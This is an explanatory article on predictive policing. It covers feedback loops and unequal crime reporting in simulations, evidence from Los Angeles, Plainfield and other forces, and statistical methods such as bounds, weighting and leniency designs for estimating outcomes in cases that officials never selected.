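Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the software's input without changing the software. Police would discard a larger share of the incidents they discover in areas that were more likely to be patrolled. In the urn model, an officer who finds a crime draws another ball and adds the new record only if the two balls have different colours.

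Suppose A and B both have a crime rate of 10%, but A gets 90% of the patrols. In 1,000 days, the officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The rule keeps 10% of A's records and 90% of B's, which leaves 9 from each area. In general, if s is A's share of patrols, the urn gains a red ball with probability s × λ_A × (1 − s) and a black one with probability (1 − s) × λ_B × s. Both probabilities include the factor s × (1 − s), so the urn gains red and black balls in the ratio of the true crime rates.

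The drawback is that the force throws away 82 of its 100 records in this example. It could instead keep them all and divide each area's count by the probability of a patrol there, which gives 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 for A and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for B. Survey statisticians have weighted unequal samples this way since the 1950s. Reported incidents don't need thinning, because people call the police wherever the patrol is, but the researchers adjust the weight of these reports so that the system doesn't undercount the area without a patrol.

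In simulations, both the urn and PredPol settled around the correct shares after this correction, though PredPol's forecasts were still noisy. The repair needs conditions that a real force may not meet:

- **Every area must have some chance of a patrol.** The simulated officer chose areas at random, with more weight on the riskier one. PredPol flags the squares with the highest predicted rates, and if nobody patrols the others, there are no discovered incidents to weight.
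- **The force must know those chances.** It has to record where officers went, which may not be where the software sent them.
- **A patrol must be equally good at finding crime everywhere.** If officers search harder in one area, its records stay too high after the correction.
- **Reports from the public must follow the true crime rate.** Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions and cite considerable evidence against it.

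### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues studied what happens when the last condition fails. Bogotá's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across the city's 19 urban districts and asks whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who told the police ranged from 13% to 33%, depending on the district.

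The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey, then deleted crimes in each district at the rate that victims there don't report them. They fitted one aftershock model to all the crimes and another to only the reported ones. Each model picked the 50 riskiest squares, about 5.7% of the city, on each of 189 days. The model fitted to all the crimes did well in every district, but the one fitted to reported crimes did not. It predicted 20.4% as many hot spots as there really were in Usaquén, where 13% of victims report, but 126.1% as many in Kennedy, where 28% report.

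On average, a square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model picked it. The model used no incidents discovered by police and had no feedback loop, so the whole disparity came from differences in who called the police. A simple moving average produced a similar pattern.

These results also make the urn model's findings less reassuring, because removing discovered incidents breaks the feedback loop but doesn't correct for unequal reporting. If two areas had equal crime but reporting rates of 28% and 13%, an urn updated only with reported incidents would settle on giving the first area 68% of the patrols (28 out of 41).

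The errors did not consistently favour wealthier districts. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and the model over-policed both middle-class and working-class districts. Akpinar and colleagues warn that the pattern may differ elsewhere. One US study they cite found that victims reported assaults most often when both victim and offender were Black. Another found that residents of Black neighbourhoods in Milwaukee called the police much less after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man.

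Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate did not fully solve the problem. If two squares in a district each have 10 crimes and victims report 20% of crimes on average, one square may by chance have 3 reports and the other 1. Dividing by 0.2 gives 15 and 5, which is the right total for the district but wrongly ranks one square above the other. In the simulation, the correction produced roughly the right number of hot spots in many districts, but often in the wrong squares. Surveys also usually record where victims live rather than where the crime happened.

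Das, Banerjee and Sun (2025), in *Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data*, found in a similar simulation that unreported crimes also distort estimates of aftershocks. With their settings, each crime set off about 0.94 further crimes on average, but fitting the model to reported crimes gave an estimate of only about 0.27, because many crimes in the chains were missing from the data. They propose a method that generates artificial crimes, deletes some to mimic non-reporting, and adjusts the model until a neural network can no longer easily tell the result from police records. They have tried it only on simulated crime.

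*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) added a feedback loop to the Bogotá simulation by assuming that police discover more incidents near predicted hot spots. Across 105 combinations of settings, its measure of unequal over-policing between districts rose on average from 0.7% to 21.5%. The share of incidents that police learned about outside the hot spots explained 69% of the differences between outcomes, while the discovery rate inside them explained about 5%. A force that wants to limit the loop should therefore focus mainly on the places that the forecast leaves out.

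### Forecasts and hot-spot maps in Baltimore

None of these studies compared forecasting with what police would otherwise do, which is often to follow a hot-spot map built from the same records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for Baltimore, where police began adopting predictive tools around 2018. It used the city's real crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols from 1 January 2019 under three methods: PredPol's model, a hot-spot map of the past month, and a hot-spot map with at least a year of data.

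Officers detected each crime in their neighbourhood with probability 1 − 0.5^k, where k was the number of officers there, so one officer would detect half the crimes on average and two would detect three-quarters. The detected crimes went into the data for the next day's patrols. The researchers ran eight versions of the simulation, with 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports from the public, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

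Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol's model detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight versions. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime in six versions, while the one-year map had the largest gap in seven. But PredPol's lead in detecting crime shrank over time, and by the last day the one-year map was detecting the most crime in six versions. Inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew in all eight versions with PredPol, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the one-year map. In most versions, it grew fastest with PredPol.

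The detection formula favours methods that spread officers out, because the first officer in a neighbourhood adds 50 percentage points to the detection rate, the second adds 25 and the third adds 12.5. Semsar and colleagues found that the methods with more equal patrols across neighbourhoods also detected more crime, but the formula makes a link like this almost inevitable.

When the model used only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. When it used all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most versions, and most of the places PredPol over-policed, including Mount Vernon and Canton, were White. In some versions the racial gap narrowed for a while because the patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, but the researchers expect it would have widened again later.

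This result is compatible with Lum and Isaac's. Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes, so they measured drift away from recorded crime. Their simulation could not detect the disparity Lum and Isaac found, because that disparity was in the records themselves. It also gave every neighbourhood the same 40% reporting rate, so it left out the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found. Equal numbers of patrols may also not mean equal treatment because, as Semsar and colleagues point out, police may use much more aggressive tactics in Black neighbourhoods.

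### What a simulation can show about a real force

Simulations can show that a feedback loop is possible and what it depends on. Semsar and colleagues describe an experiment that Chapman and colleagues published in 2022. The researchers scattered crimes at random across a map, so that no place was truly riskier, and had PredPol's model send police to the ten top-ranked regions. Hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days, but none appeared when the researchers removed the feedback. The model can therefore produce hot spots even when no place is riskier, at least if patrols discover crimes and those crimes are added to the data.

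How much of this happens in a given city depends on quantities the researchers had to assume, such as the increase in recorded crime from a patrol, which Lum and Isaac set at 20%, and the share of records that come from the public. Most of the simulations also leave out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, fewer people in patrolled areas will have crimes to report, and the model may move officers away from places where the patrols were working.

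None of the simulations described here used forecasts that a police force had received, so none can show that a particular force had a feedback loop. A force could test for one if its records showed whether a caller or a patrol reported each incident, which squares the software flagged each day, and where officers went. It could then refit the model without the incidents that patrols found and see how much the forecasts changed.

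## Predictive policing in use

Los Angeles police received PredPol's forecasts for more than eight years, first in an experiment and then across the department. The simulations assume that officers go where the software sends them and that what they find there goes back into the data. Records from Los Angeles and a few smaller forces show how far both assumptions held.

### The Los Angeles trial

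*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the aftershock model with the department's crime analysts. The trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. For each shift, the model and an analyst separately marked 20 boxes, 150 metres on a side, as likely places for burglaries, car thefts or thefts from vehicles. A random draw decided which map officers would get for the next 24 hours. The two maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that some came from a model. Officers were told to spend their spare time on shift in the boxes.

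| Division | Days (model / analyst) | Crimes inside the model's boxes | Crimes inside the analyst's boxes | Crimes a day in the division, model days | Crimes a day in the division, analyst days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 / 62 | 6.4% | 3.2% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 70 / 82 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 117 / 117 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 8.4 | at least 8.0 |

About twice as many crimes fell inside the model's boxes as inside the analysts' boxes, though both missed more than 90% of crimes because the boxes covered only about 1% of a division or less. Patrols might prevent the crimes a map predicted, so the researchers also scored the Southwest maps that officers never received. On those days, the model's boxes contained 4.7% of crimes and the analyst's contained 2.1%, while boxes placed at random would have contained 1%. The model also did better than an analyst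 in two districts of Kent, England, where officers saw neither map.

Much of the advantage may come from the model's use of a longer period of data. The Los Angeles analysts followed the past few days' crimes, and only 27% of their boxes stayed in place the next day. The model used a year of data and kept 97% of its boxes the next day and 62% after a month. The trial didn't include a hot-spot map based on a year of data, the kind that did well late in the Baltimore simulation, so it can't show how much the aftershocks added. It does show that the model keeps sending patrols to many of the same blocks for at least a month, which a feedback loop would need.

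The researchers' main claim is that patrols guided by the model cut crime by 7.4%. They related the number of crimes in a division each day to the minutes officers spent in the boxes. On model days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average level of patrol, that amounts to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had 58. On analyst days, the estimate was half as large and could not be distinguished from zero.

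That comparison is weak. The gap between the two estimates is smaller than its margin of error, and Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, acknowledged that the trial could not show that the model prevented more crime than the analysts did. The trial also randomized only the map, and officers decided how many minutes to spend in the boxes. Officers have more spare time on quiet days, so days with little crime would show more minutes in the boxes even if the patrols prevented nothing.

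Comparing total crime on the two kinds of day avoids this problem, and the totals in the table are almost the same. The Southwest analyst figure leaves out some shifts, so it is a minimum. With numbers this small, a true difference of 4% could easily go undetected. Five of the trial's seven authors were founders or board members of PredPol.

### Arrests on the two kinds of day

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the model led to racially biased arrests. They found no significant difference between model days and analyst days in how arrests divided among Black, Latino and white people, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower on model days in Southwest. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when the model chose the boxes. The researchers attribute this to higher crime in those boxes, since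 arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill.

This test can detect a change in who gets arrested when officers use the model's map instead of the analyst's, but not a bias that both maps share. Suppose Black residents commit 30% of the offences in a division but make up 50% of the people arrested, whichever map officers use. The test compares 50% with 50% and shows no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis gives no guidance on whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

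The test would also miss a long-run feedback loop. The model and the analysts drew on the same crime records, so any extra crimes that officers recorded on model days would also have appeared on the analysts' maps, and the loop would have affected both kinds of day. The trial lasted less than eight months in each division, and Semsar and colleagues point out that it did not examine where police concentrate after long use of the model.

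Dividing arrests by recorded crimes can also hide a feedback loop, because officers who find more crime where they patrol raise both numbers. And arrests make up only 1.6% of the roughly 1.5 million contacts the Los Angeles police have with the public each year, so the model could have increased stops and searches of one group without changing the results.

### How Los Angeles used the software after the trial

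The Office of the Inspector General of the Los Angeles Police Commission, the department's civilian oversight body, examined the programme in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). By then every division had access to the software but used it only for car theft and theft from vehicles. Location trackers in police cars logged 24,247 visits to PredPol boxes in January 2019. About three-quarters lasted less than a minute, which suggests that officers were only driving past. The average visit lasted just over three minutes, compared with 20 minutes in the trial, although officers in the trial had logged their own stops.

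The inspector general could not tell whether the software reduced crime. Patrol time in the boxes rose by 41% between 2017 and 2018 while vehicle crime fell by 3%, but the department's two systems for tracking that time gave very different totals. For one division, the first system recorded 3,877 hours in a year and the second 901. The box with the most visits, 458 in a month, contained a police building.

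In October 2019, Los Angeles police chief Michel Moore announced changes to the department's predictive policing programme but rejected the criticism that it unfairly targeted Latino and Black neighbourhoods, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. He ended the programme in April 2020. In a memo, he attributed the decision to the city's financial crisis during the pandemic rather than to activists' concerns, according to BuzzFeed News. The company had supplied the software free a year earlier, but Moore now expected it to cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) reported.

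### Where PredPol predicted crime

In 2020 and 2021 reporters downloaded PredPol forecasts from an unsecured server. The Markup analysed 5.9 million of them, produced for 38 American police and sheriff's departments between 2018 and 2021. The reporters counted the predictions in each census block group and compared the residents of the most-targeted 5% with those of the whole jurisdiction.

The most-targeted areas had a higher share of Black residents than the jurisdiction as a whole in 25 of the 38 places, of Latino residents in 21, of white residents in only 8, and of households earning under $45,000 in 27. In Salisbury, Maryland, at least 26% of residents in the typical block group were Black, compared with at least 51% in the most-targeted ones. Across all block groups, the link was weaker. The median correlation between the number of predictions and the share of residents was 0.16 for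 Black residents and −0.26 for white residents, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

Some of the exceptions were easy to explain. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks in wealthier, whiter areas, and the analysis counted them as predictions for the people living nearby.

MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said that one Texas department had set up too many shifts, which produced duplicate predictions. He also said that the files for at least 20 departments included test reports from after those departments had stopped using the software. The reporters had already removed predictions from outside the dates of use they confirmed through departments and contracts. They kept the duplicates because police had received them.

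MacDonald's more important reply was that the software has no information about who lives where, and that areas with more boxes had residents who reported more crime. This may well be true, but the leaked forecasts cannot be used to test it, because they show which neighbourhoods PredPol targeted but not how much crime each one had. Even if it is true, it does not make the boxes fair, because the Bogotá simulation showed that differences in reporting alone can misdirect patrols. PredPol also knew of the likely disparity. One of its founders led a 2018 study that estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The researchers found a version that spread patrols more evenly, but it was less accurate. The company did not adopt it, saying it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most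 victims.

The leak also showed that the software had produced nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey, although PredPol had responded to the Oakland study by saying that it did not forecast drug crime. MacDonald said the company advises against such predictions but that police agencies make their own decisions.

### Accuracy in Plainfield

To test accuracy fairly, a researcher needs to know which boxes police visited, because a patrol might have deterred the predicted crime. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, gave reporters enough of these records. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018, all for boxes police had not visited, with the city's crime reports. A prediction counted as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the box during the predicted shift.

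| | Predictions | Correct predictions | Crimes reported | Crimes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |

The success rates of 0.6% and 0.1%, which drew the most attention, make the software look worse than it was. With 139 robberies and assaults and 5,722 predictions, even a forecaster who anticipated every crime would have had a success rate of only about 2.4%, unless several predictions matched the same crime. The share of crimes predicted is a better measure. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the prediction boxes covered roughly 2% of the city and the day for robbery and assault, and less than 4% for burglary. The software therefore did about seven times better than chance on robbery and assault, and perhaps twice as well as chance on burglary, though eight successes are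 too few to be sure. The Markup's verdict that the software was slightly better than throwing darts at a map is too harsh for robbery and assault.

Beating chance is a low standard, though, since officers already know where crime is common. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. Neither study tested the software against a simple map of past crime.

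### Lists of people

Some forces have ranked people instead of places. In 2013 Chicago's police began a pilot that listed the people an algorithm rated most likely to be involved in gun violence, as victims or perpetrators. The department passed the names to local commanders, who were supposed to intervene before anyone was hurt. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by the research institute RAND, compared the listed people with similar people who were not listed. Being listed made no difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed, but listed people were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings.

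mathbabe's *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), a blog post by a critic of the list, pointed out that the police cited the share of arrested people who were on it as proof that it worked. If being on the list made people more likely to be arrested, the list helped to produce this evidence of its own accuracy, which is a feedback loop through evaluation. In 2017 the Chicago Sun-Times found that 85% of the people with the highest scores were Black men, some with no record of violence.

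In Los Angeles, a separate programme called LASER gave people points and asked each police area to list its 12 highest scorers as "chronic offenders". A person got five points each for gang membership, parole or probation, and violent or gun-related arrests, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the previous two years. Officers received the names so they could look for these people, and any resulting contact could raise the score that had put the person on the list.

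The Office of the Inspector General found that most people had fewer than five such contacts on file, but several had between 20 and 45. Those contacts alone gave them at least as many points as most people in the database had in total, since 59% had 25 points or fewer. Staff said that only interviews about incidents involving a gun counted as such contacts, though no written rule defined the term. Police in some areas ignored the points and chose people on officers' recommendations. Among the people whose points the database broke down, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

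The list's effect on those people was probably smaller than its critics feared. When officers tried to visit or check on someone, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time. The inspector general could not tell whether about half of the recorded activity was related to the list. The department suspended the list in August 2018 and proposed to stop counting police contacts. By contrast, the Tampa Bay Times found that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, sent deputies to check on listed people more than 12,500 times. At least one in ten people on that list were minors.

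### Police use now

PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, lost many customers before it closed. Of the 13 agencies that answered reporters' questions in 2021, 11 said they no longer used the software. In 2023 the company planned to shut down at the end of the year. SoundThinking, known for its gunshot detectors, hired Geolitica's engineers and was moving its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the forecasting code, so American forces can't use the results from Los Angeles and Plainfield to judge how well the replacement works.

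In February 2025 Amnesty International's British branch reported that at least 33 police forces, almost three-quarters of those in the United Kingdom, had used predictive policing tools. Of these, 32 had forecast crime in places and 11 had assessed the risk posed by individuals. The count includes past use, so fewer forces may use the tools today. Amnesty argued that the tools use data from racially biased policing, such as stop and search, and called for a ban. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect police with finite resources to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime. That is a reasonable defence of targeting, but it relies on people everywhere being about equally likely to report crime.

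The British government wants to expand predictive policing, while the European Union has banned some forecasts about individuals. In August 2025 ministers announced £4 million for a map of England and Wales that would use AI to forecast where crime is likely, which they aim to finish by 2030. The map is meant to combine police records with data from councils and social services, so it would also reflect those agencies' choices about whom to investigate.

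### What researchers have measured of feedback

No one has measured a complete feedback loop in a working police force. There is evidence on each of its steps, however.

Predictive policing software can create a feedback loop only if officers follow its forecasts. Los Angeles officers followed them during the trial, but in 2019 they mostly drove past the predicted boxes. In Plainfield, patrols entered only 129 of 23,760 predicted boxes during the predicted shift, and officials said even those were coincidences. Where officers ignore the software, their ordinary patrols may still shape police records.

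A runaway loop requires patrols to increase recorded crime wherever officers go. The best evidence on this comes from the Southwest division, where the model's boxes contained 4.7% of the targeted crimes when officers did not have the map and 3.9% when they did. This drop is small enough to be chance, but a drop is plausible for burglary and car theft, which victims usually report and patrols may deter. Similarly, The Markup found that in 11 departments the arrest rate in predicted areas was the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. None of this evidence covers forecasts of drug crime.

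Finally, the new records must reach the model for a feedback loop to form. In the Los Angeles trial they did, because the software recalculated its forecasts every night from the latest year of crime reports. The software did not account for where officers had been, so Mohler and colleagues suggested adding patrol times and locations to later models.

A feedback loop is therefore less likely for the property crimes that PredPol recommended forecasting than for the drug crimes in the Oakland simulation. A direct test would need to keep the two methods' data separate, which the Los Angeles trial did not do. A police force could use the software in only some divisions for several years, build each division's forecasts only from its own records, and compare how recorded crime changes in each division relative to crime reported in a victim survey.

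## Estimating what unselected cases would have shown

Few agencies will keep data from two methods separate for several years, and many have never checked anyone at random. But they have files on the cases they selected, and usually a list of those they didn't. Statisticians and economists have several ways to use these records to estimate what the unselected cases would have shown. Each assumes something about how officials chose cases, and the methods that give the most precise answers need the assumptions that are hardest to defend.

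### Bounds

Suppose a benefits office received 20,000 claims, checked 1,000 and found errors in 300. If none of the other 19,000 claims contains an error, the overall error rate is 300 ÷ 20,000, or 1.5%. If all of them do, it is 19,300 ÷ 20,000, or 96.5%. The true rate must lie between these bounds, however officials chose which claims to check. The range is 95 percentage points wide because the office left 95% of its claims unchecked. An office ten times the size that also checked 5% would get a range just as wide.

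The range narrows a great deal under the mild assumption that unchecked claims are, on average, no more likely to contain errors than checked ones. At most 30% of all claims are then wrong, which is at most 6,000 claims, and the office's 300 finds are at least 5% of them. The assumption holds overall if officials choose better than a lottery would, but it can fail within a group. The Swedish parental benefit model was poor at finding wealthier people who had broken the rules, so the wealthier people the agency did not investigate may have been no more honest than those it did.

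Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, build on the economist Charles Manski's work on such bounds. They let the analyst set limits on

P(Y=1 | X, S=0) − P(Y=1 | X, S=1)

which is the difference in error rates between unselected and selected cases that look the same on file. Ordinary methods set this difference to zero. If the office believes that between 3% and 15% of its unchecked claims contain errors, against 30% of the checked ones, its overall rate lies between 4.4% and 15.8%.

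One way to set the limits is to use a related outcome that the agency can see for everyone. Banks can look at whether a rejected applicant defaulted on another lender's loan. A benefits office might use overpayments later revealed by employers' payroll records, since those records arrive whether or not the office investigated the case.

The method also shows how easily unrecorded reasons for selection could overturn a conclusion. Rambachan and colleagues applied it to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored those reasons, the bank's credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated a "breakdown" level, the amount of unrecorded selection at which that gap would disappear. People who know the bank can judge whether that much is plausible.

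Breakdown levels can be very low when an agency checks few cases. Suppose an office has 10,000 claims from each of two groups and checks 500 from each. It finds 150 errors in the first group and 100 in the second, so the hit rates are 30% and 20%. The two groups would still have the same total number of errors if the 9,500 unchecked claims in the second group contained 50 more errors than those in the first, a difference of about half a percentage point.

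### Weighting by the chance of selection

To get a single figure instead of a range, the office can weight each checked claim by the inverse of its selection probability. Suppose 4,000 of its 20,000 claims come from people who recently moved house, and it checked their claims far more often than others.

| | Movers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Checked | 800 | 200 |
| Errors found | 280 | 20 |
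| Selection probability | 20% | 1.25% |
| Each checked claim counts as | 5 claims | 80 claims |
| Estimated errors | 1,400 | 1,600 |

The estimate is 3,000 errors, or 15%, which is half the rate among the checked claims. The correction for patrol records in the urn model used the same arithmetic.

Imputation reaches the same answer from the other side. The office predicts an outcome for each unchecked claim from checked claims that resemble it, here 35% for movers and 10% for others, and adds the predictions to the errors it found. Analysts often combine the two methods. With p(X) for the selection probability and m(X) for the predicted risk, each claim contributes

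m(X) + (S ÷ p(X)) × (Y − m(X))

and the average over all claims is the estimated error rate. In large samples this is correct if either the probabilities or the predictions are correct, so the analysts have two chances to get it right.

All of these versions work only if the files contain everything that both influenced selection and relates to the outcome. Suppose the 200 checks on non-movers all followed tips and found 20 errors, while only 1% of the other 15,800 claims contain errors. The true number of errors among non-movers is then 178, but the weighted estimate is 1,600, because each error found is counted 80 times.

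Schubert and colleagues tested weighting by selection probability in a simulation where doctors chose whom to test partly by a clinical sign that the model could not see. A model fitted to tested patients ranked untested ones worse than chance, scoring 0.378 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Weighting by selection probabilities estimated from the model's own input left the score at 0.378. Weighting by the true probabilities, which took account of the hidden sign, raised it to 0.638.

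Training the model to predict only the kind of disease that its input could reveal also raised the figure to 0.638. The same held with real patients, where models trained on types of heart attack that usually show on an electrocardiogram scored between 0.680 and 0.709 among untested patients. A benefits office could similarly predict only the errors its database can help detect, such as undeclared wages, and leave out those the office finds only through tips. Its labels would then have to record what kind of error each investigator found.

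### Strict cut-offs and cases nobody opens

Weighting also needs every kind of case to have had some chance of selection, and a strict cut-off removes that chance for cases below it. If an office checks every claim that scores above 0.8 and none below, the lower-scoring claims have a selection probability of 0. No checked claim can represent them, and the formula would divide by zero. Staff who follow a score more closely can therefore learn less from their own files about the cases it ranked low.

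Very small selection probabilities also make the estimates unreliable. If an office opens ten of 10,000 claims, each one counts as 1,000 claims in the estimate. With a true error rate of 10%, the correct total is 1,000 errors, but there is a 35% chance that the office finds no errors and estimates zero, and a 26% chance that it finds two or more and estimates at least 2,000. Chang and Wiens point out that threshold decisions tend to produce probabilities this extreme. A cut-off that moves with the budget helps a little. If the office checks the top 2% of scores one year and the top 6% the next, the second year's files contain outcomes for the kinds of cases it left unchecked in the first.

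Chang and Wiens propose a more elaborate form of imputation for data in which unchecked people count as clean. The model learns from the tested cases, guesses an outcome for each untested one, and refits to everyone. It adjusts its guesses for how likely each person was to be tested, and repeats the guessing and refitting until the results settle. In simulations and a hospital task, this narrowed gaps between groups without ranking patients less accurately. The model still learns nothing about people who had no chance of being tested.

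For those cases, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested using the officials' own judgement. In their work on the child maltreatment hotline, they first predicted which calls the workers would send for investigation. Where the predicted chance was below 5%, they trusted the workers' decision and labelled the call as one where nothing was wrong. They weighted the remaining investigated calls in the usual way. With the real labels, this barely changed the model's performance, because workers confidently screened out few calls and the ordinary model already scored those calls low. It helped a great deal with the partly artificial labels, where there were many such calls.

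The method depends on workers agreeing because they are right. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, extended it to records in which only one worker assessed each case. They checked whether the predicted decision came from many workers' past choices or mostly from those of one or two people. They warn that workers may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a prejudice, and that the records alone cannot rule this out. They suggest comparing the consistent decisions across different groups.

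The danger is greater in audits than at the hotline. Call workers skip a call because they think the child is safe, but a tax office may skip a complicated return because auditing it costs too much. If every examiner skipped such returns, the method would record them all as honest. This is the same mistake as counting unchecked claimants as clean, though it affects fewer people.

### Officials who open different numbers of cases

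One official may leave alone a case that a colleague would have opened. If cases are assigned at random, the colleague's files give some evidence of what the first official missed. *The Selective Labels Problem* used this idea in contraction, a method designed for bail decisions.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. One releases 900 and the other releases 700, of whom 126 fail to appear in court. To test a risk score, researchers start with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know, and remove the 200 with the highest scores. If 95 of the remaining 700 failed to appear, then applying the score after the lenient judge's decisions leads to fewer failures to appear than the stricter judge's decisions do, at the same release rate. Researchers cannot use this method for release rates above the most lenient judge's. A 2018 study of bail by Jon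 Kleinberg and colleagues also relied on the near-random assignment of judges. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) reports that the study found an algorithm could be more accurate than judges and also reduce racial disparities.

In an investigating agency the roles swap, because the agency learns the outcome when it acts. Imagine two screeners at a benefits office, Anna and Ben, who each receive 1,000 applications at random:

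| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Applications opened | 300 | 100 |
| Errors found | 60 | 25 |
| Hit rate | 20% | 25% |

If the top 100 of Anna's 300 cases by score contain 35 errors, then Anna's screening followed by the score finds ten more errors than Ben does with the same number of investigations. This does not show how the score would perform alone, since it might have picked many of the 700 applications that Anna did not select.

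Random assignment also tightens the bounds. Based on Anna's files alone, the error rate is between 6% and 76%, or between 6% and 20% if unopened applications contain errors no more often than opened ones. Under the same assumption, the range from Ben's files alone is 2.5% to 25%. Because the two caseloads differ only by chance, Anna's narrower range also applies to Ben's applicants.

Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out when such data give an exact answer. They treat the assigned official as an instrumental variable, something that changes whether a case is selected but has no other connection to its outcome. With Z for the official, their formula is

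P(Y=1 | X) = Cov(S × Y, Z | X) ÷ Cov(S, Z | X)

When two officials handle applications with the same recorded details X, the estimated error rate among the extra cases one of them opened is the number of extra errors that official found divided by the number of extra cases. Anna opened 200 more applications than Ben and found 35 more errors, which gives a rate of 17.5%.

The 17.5% figure is the error rate for all applications only if the clues that lead Anna to open more cases than Ben are unrelated to whether there is an error. This condition would hold if Anna were 20 percentage points more likely than Ben to open any application, whatever clues it contained. In practice, her extra cases are probably much more suspicious than those neither of them opened, in which case 17.5% is too high for all applications. Chen and colleagues consider the condition too strong for most uses. They derive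 bounds that do not require it, and a way to train a model that performs well across the whole range.

### Extrapolating to an official who opens everything

Arnold and colleagues imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If the court assigned defendants to that judge at random, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the researchers extrapolate from the most lenient real ones. If judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants see misconduct rates of 20%, 23% and 26%, extending the straight line through those points gives a rate of 29% for a judge who releases everyone.

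They used this method in New York City to measure discrimination in risk scores, which they define as a gap between Black and white defendants who have the same potential for misconduct. An ordinary score was 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher for the Black defendants. In a score that adds up weighted inputs, the gap is

gap = sum over inputs of (the input's weight × the difference in that input between equally risky Black and white defendants)

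If Black defendants have more past convictions than equally risky white defendants, and each conviction raises the score, the gap grows. Subtracting the difference between equally risky Black and white defendants from each input before fitting the model removed the gap. The new model's average squared error was also 12.1% lower, because the researchers had corrected for the missing outcomes. However, misconduct includes rearrest for a new crime, which depends partly on whom the police arrest, and extrapolation cannot correct for that.

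For investigations, the counterpart of the supremely lenient judge is an official who opens every case, whose caseload would be a random sample. Real investigators are much further from this extreme than judges are from theirs. Suppose investigators who open 10%, 20% and 30% of their cases have hit rates of 30%, 27% and 24%. A straight line puts the hit rate at 3% for someone who opens every case. If the last hit rate were 24.3% instead, the figures would fit a curve that falls by a tenth at each step, and the estimate would be 12%. For the judges, the same two methods give 29% and 30%.

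### Conditions that courts meet and agencies may not

Investigators often both choose a case and record what is wrong with it, as Chicago's food inspectors do, whereas a bail judge does not decide whether a released defendant turns up in court. If Anna writes up trivial errors that Ben ignores, some of the extra errors in her files come from her stricter recording rather than from opening more cases. Chen and colleagues' formula assumes that this cannot happen. Agencies can avoid the problem by separating the two jobs. At the child maltreatment hotline, one person screens the call and a social worker visits the home, so researchers could compare screeners, provided the choice of screener didn't influence who made the visit.

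Assignment also has to be close to random. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide to such studies, gives shift rotation as one way to achieve this. But hotline staff who work nights or weekends may receive different kinds of calls than their colleagues do, so a fair comparison would be between people who worked the same shifts. Chicago's inspector groups mostly kept to their own parts of the city, which rules out a simple comparison of their results.

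Small caseloads distort the measurement too. If an official handled only 20 cases, each case makes up 5% of the record, so the official's measured tendency to open cases partly reflects the case under study. *Leniency Designs* recommends a method that leaves out each case when measuring the tendency of the official who handled it.

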